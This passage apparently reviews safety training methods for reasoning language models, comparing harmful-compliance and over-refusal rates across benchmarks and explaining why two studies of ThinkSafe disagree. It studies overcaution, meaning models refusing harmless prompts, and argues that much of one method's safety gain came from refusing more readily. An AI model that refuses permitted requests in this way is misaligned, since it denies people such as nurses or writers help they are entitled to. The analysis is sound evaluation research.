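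Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on refusals and ordinary answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a similarly small model. Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

In the paper's own tests, ThinkSafe made both of these larger models much safer. The reasoning score is an average over four mathematics and science benchmarks, and the other columns are percentages of prompts.

| Model | HarmBench, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | XSTest, harmless refused | Reasoning |
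|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05 → 9.14 | 38.35 → 7.35 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.08 → 78.42 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.33 → 27.08 | 49.70 → 21.15 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.68 → 67.57 |

Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the results, which could favour ThinkSafe. But the results were almost the same when a different classifier, WildGuard, filtered the data.

Lee and colleagues also removed the reasoning traces from the refusals but kept them in the ordinary answers. The average error of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the safety tests rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. This suggests that a model learns more from refusals that include reasoning. However, the average error is the mean of three rates of harmful responses and one rate of over-refusal, so a rise of about 58 points in over-refusal alone could produce the same change. DirectRefusal,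 a similar form of training, raised over-refusal in this model by almost 50 points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, removing the traces slightly lowered the average error.

### Nine defences and two error rates

Ri and colleagues also tested nine defences on their difficult harmful and harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the harmful-compliance rate, then the over-refusal rate, in percent.

| Defence | What it does | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | gpt-oss-20b |
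|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| PSR | Checks the trace every 32 tokens and rewrites harmful parts | 86.9 / 6.1 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 29.8 / 42.7 |
| SafeRemind | Inserts safety reminders | 80.8 / 11.0 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 21.3 / 49.2 |
| SafePath, untrained | Supplies a safety opening | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| STAR-1 | Trains on 1,000 traces based on safety policies | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
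| SafeKey | Adds training on the sentence that turns a trace towards safety | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | Trains on early refusals of harmful prompts | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
| ThinkSafe | Trains on the model's own refusals and answers | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | Rewards safety reasoning that matches the risk | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
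| STAIR | Trains on preferred responses found by search | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

None of the nine defences lowered both error rates on any of the study's four models, including Olmo-3-7B-Think. The three defences that add text at answer time raised Phi-4-Reasoning's over-refusal rate to more than 70%, slightly above its refusal rate on harmful prompts. R1-ACT raised over-refusal on all four models, perhaps because its 959 training examples all pair a harmful instruction with a refusal.

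The added text also made traces more one-sided. With SafePath's opening, Olmo's traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance an average of 0.56 times, down from 1.43. Switches that significantly changed the outcome fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per trace. The opening seems to work by starting the trace on the side of refusal rather than by making the model weigh the request more carefully.

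### Why the two tests of ThinkSafe disagree

Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had an over-refusal rate of 1.2% after ThinkSafe, while Ri and colleagues found a rate of 44.6%. An important difference is that they used different harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues used XSTest, and Qwen3-8B already answered nearly all of its harmless questions. Many of the harmless prompts that Ri and colleagues used are much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

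Suppose a model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses if the score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores in each set of prompts form a bell curve of the same width. Lowering the threshold mostly affects prompts whose scores are just below it. Lowering it enough to raise refusals from 6.0% to 44.6% on the difficult harmless prompts would raise them from 0.4% to only about 11% on XSTest.

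The table applies this calculation to three methods that both groups trained on Qwen3-8B. All figures are over-refusal rates in percent.

| Training | Difficult prompts, measured | XSTest, predicted | XSTest, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | – | 0.4 |
| STAR-1 | 45.5 | 11 | 6.8 |
| SafeKey | 28.0 | 5 | 8.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 44.6 | 11 | 1.2 |

The choice of prompts is roughly enough to explain the gap between the two studies for STAR-1 and SafeKey, but explains only part of it for ThinkSafe. The rest may come from differences in training, since Ri and colleagues trained their own version of ThinkSafe for one pass through the data instead of three, adjusted more of the model's layers and used a different loss function. Lee and colleagues have released their trained models, so running these on OR-Bench-Hard would help settle the question.

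By the same calculation, a lower threshold for refusing would by itself cut harmful compliance from 86.9% to about 38%, compared with the 30.9% measured with ThinkSafe. By this rough estimate, most of ThinkSafe's safety gain came from a greater readiness to refuse, and a smaller part came from better judgement.

Neither over-refusal rate describes ordinary use. Most people rarely ask anything like the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, so their rate of wrong refusals would be far below 44.6%, though nurses, security researchers and crime writers might see a rate well above 1.2%. Some of the labels are also debatable. Kim and colleagues left out JailbreakBench's harmless prompts because some looked harmful on closer inspection, and refusing such a prompt may not be a mistake.

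### Matching safety reasoning to risk

RAPO, from Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the closest of these methods to adaptive thinking for safety. It trains a model to reason more about safety when a prompt is riskier, whereas the selectors trained on mathematics learn to think more about difficult questions. The model always thinks, so RAPO controls only how much of the trace is about safety.

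Training has two stages, which Ri and colleagues reproduced with 800 prompts per stage. The model first learns from examples whose traces begin with safety reasoning. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which another model scores its response and rewards safety reasoning in proportion to the risk. Half of the prompts in the second stage are harmless, so a model that refuses everything should earn less reward.

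On Qwen3-8B, RAPO balanced the two errors better than ThinkSafe, with slightly more harmful compliance (34.7% against 30.9%) but clearly less over-refusal (35.0% against 44.6%). Only lowering the model's threshold for refusing would have left harmful compliance at about 48% at RAPO's over-refusal rate. On Olmo, RAPO cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 17.7%, while over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. Lowering the threshold to reach the same over-refusal rate would have left harmful compliance at about 40%. RAPO therefore seems to have improved both models' judgement as well as making them more cautious.

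RAPO made both errors worse on Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. Its original code assumes Qwen3's trace format, so Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for these two models, one of which sometimes fails to end its trace. The poor results could come from that adaptation or from the method itself.
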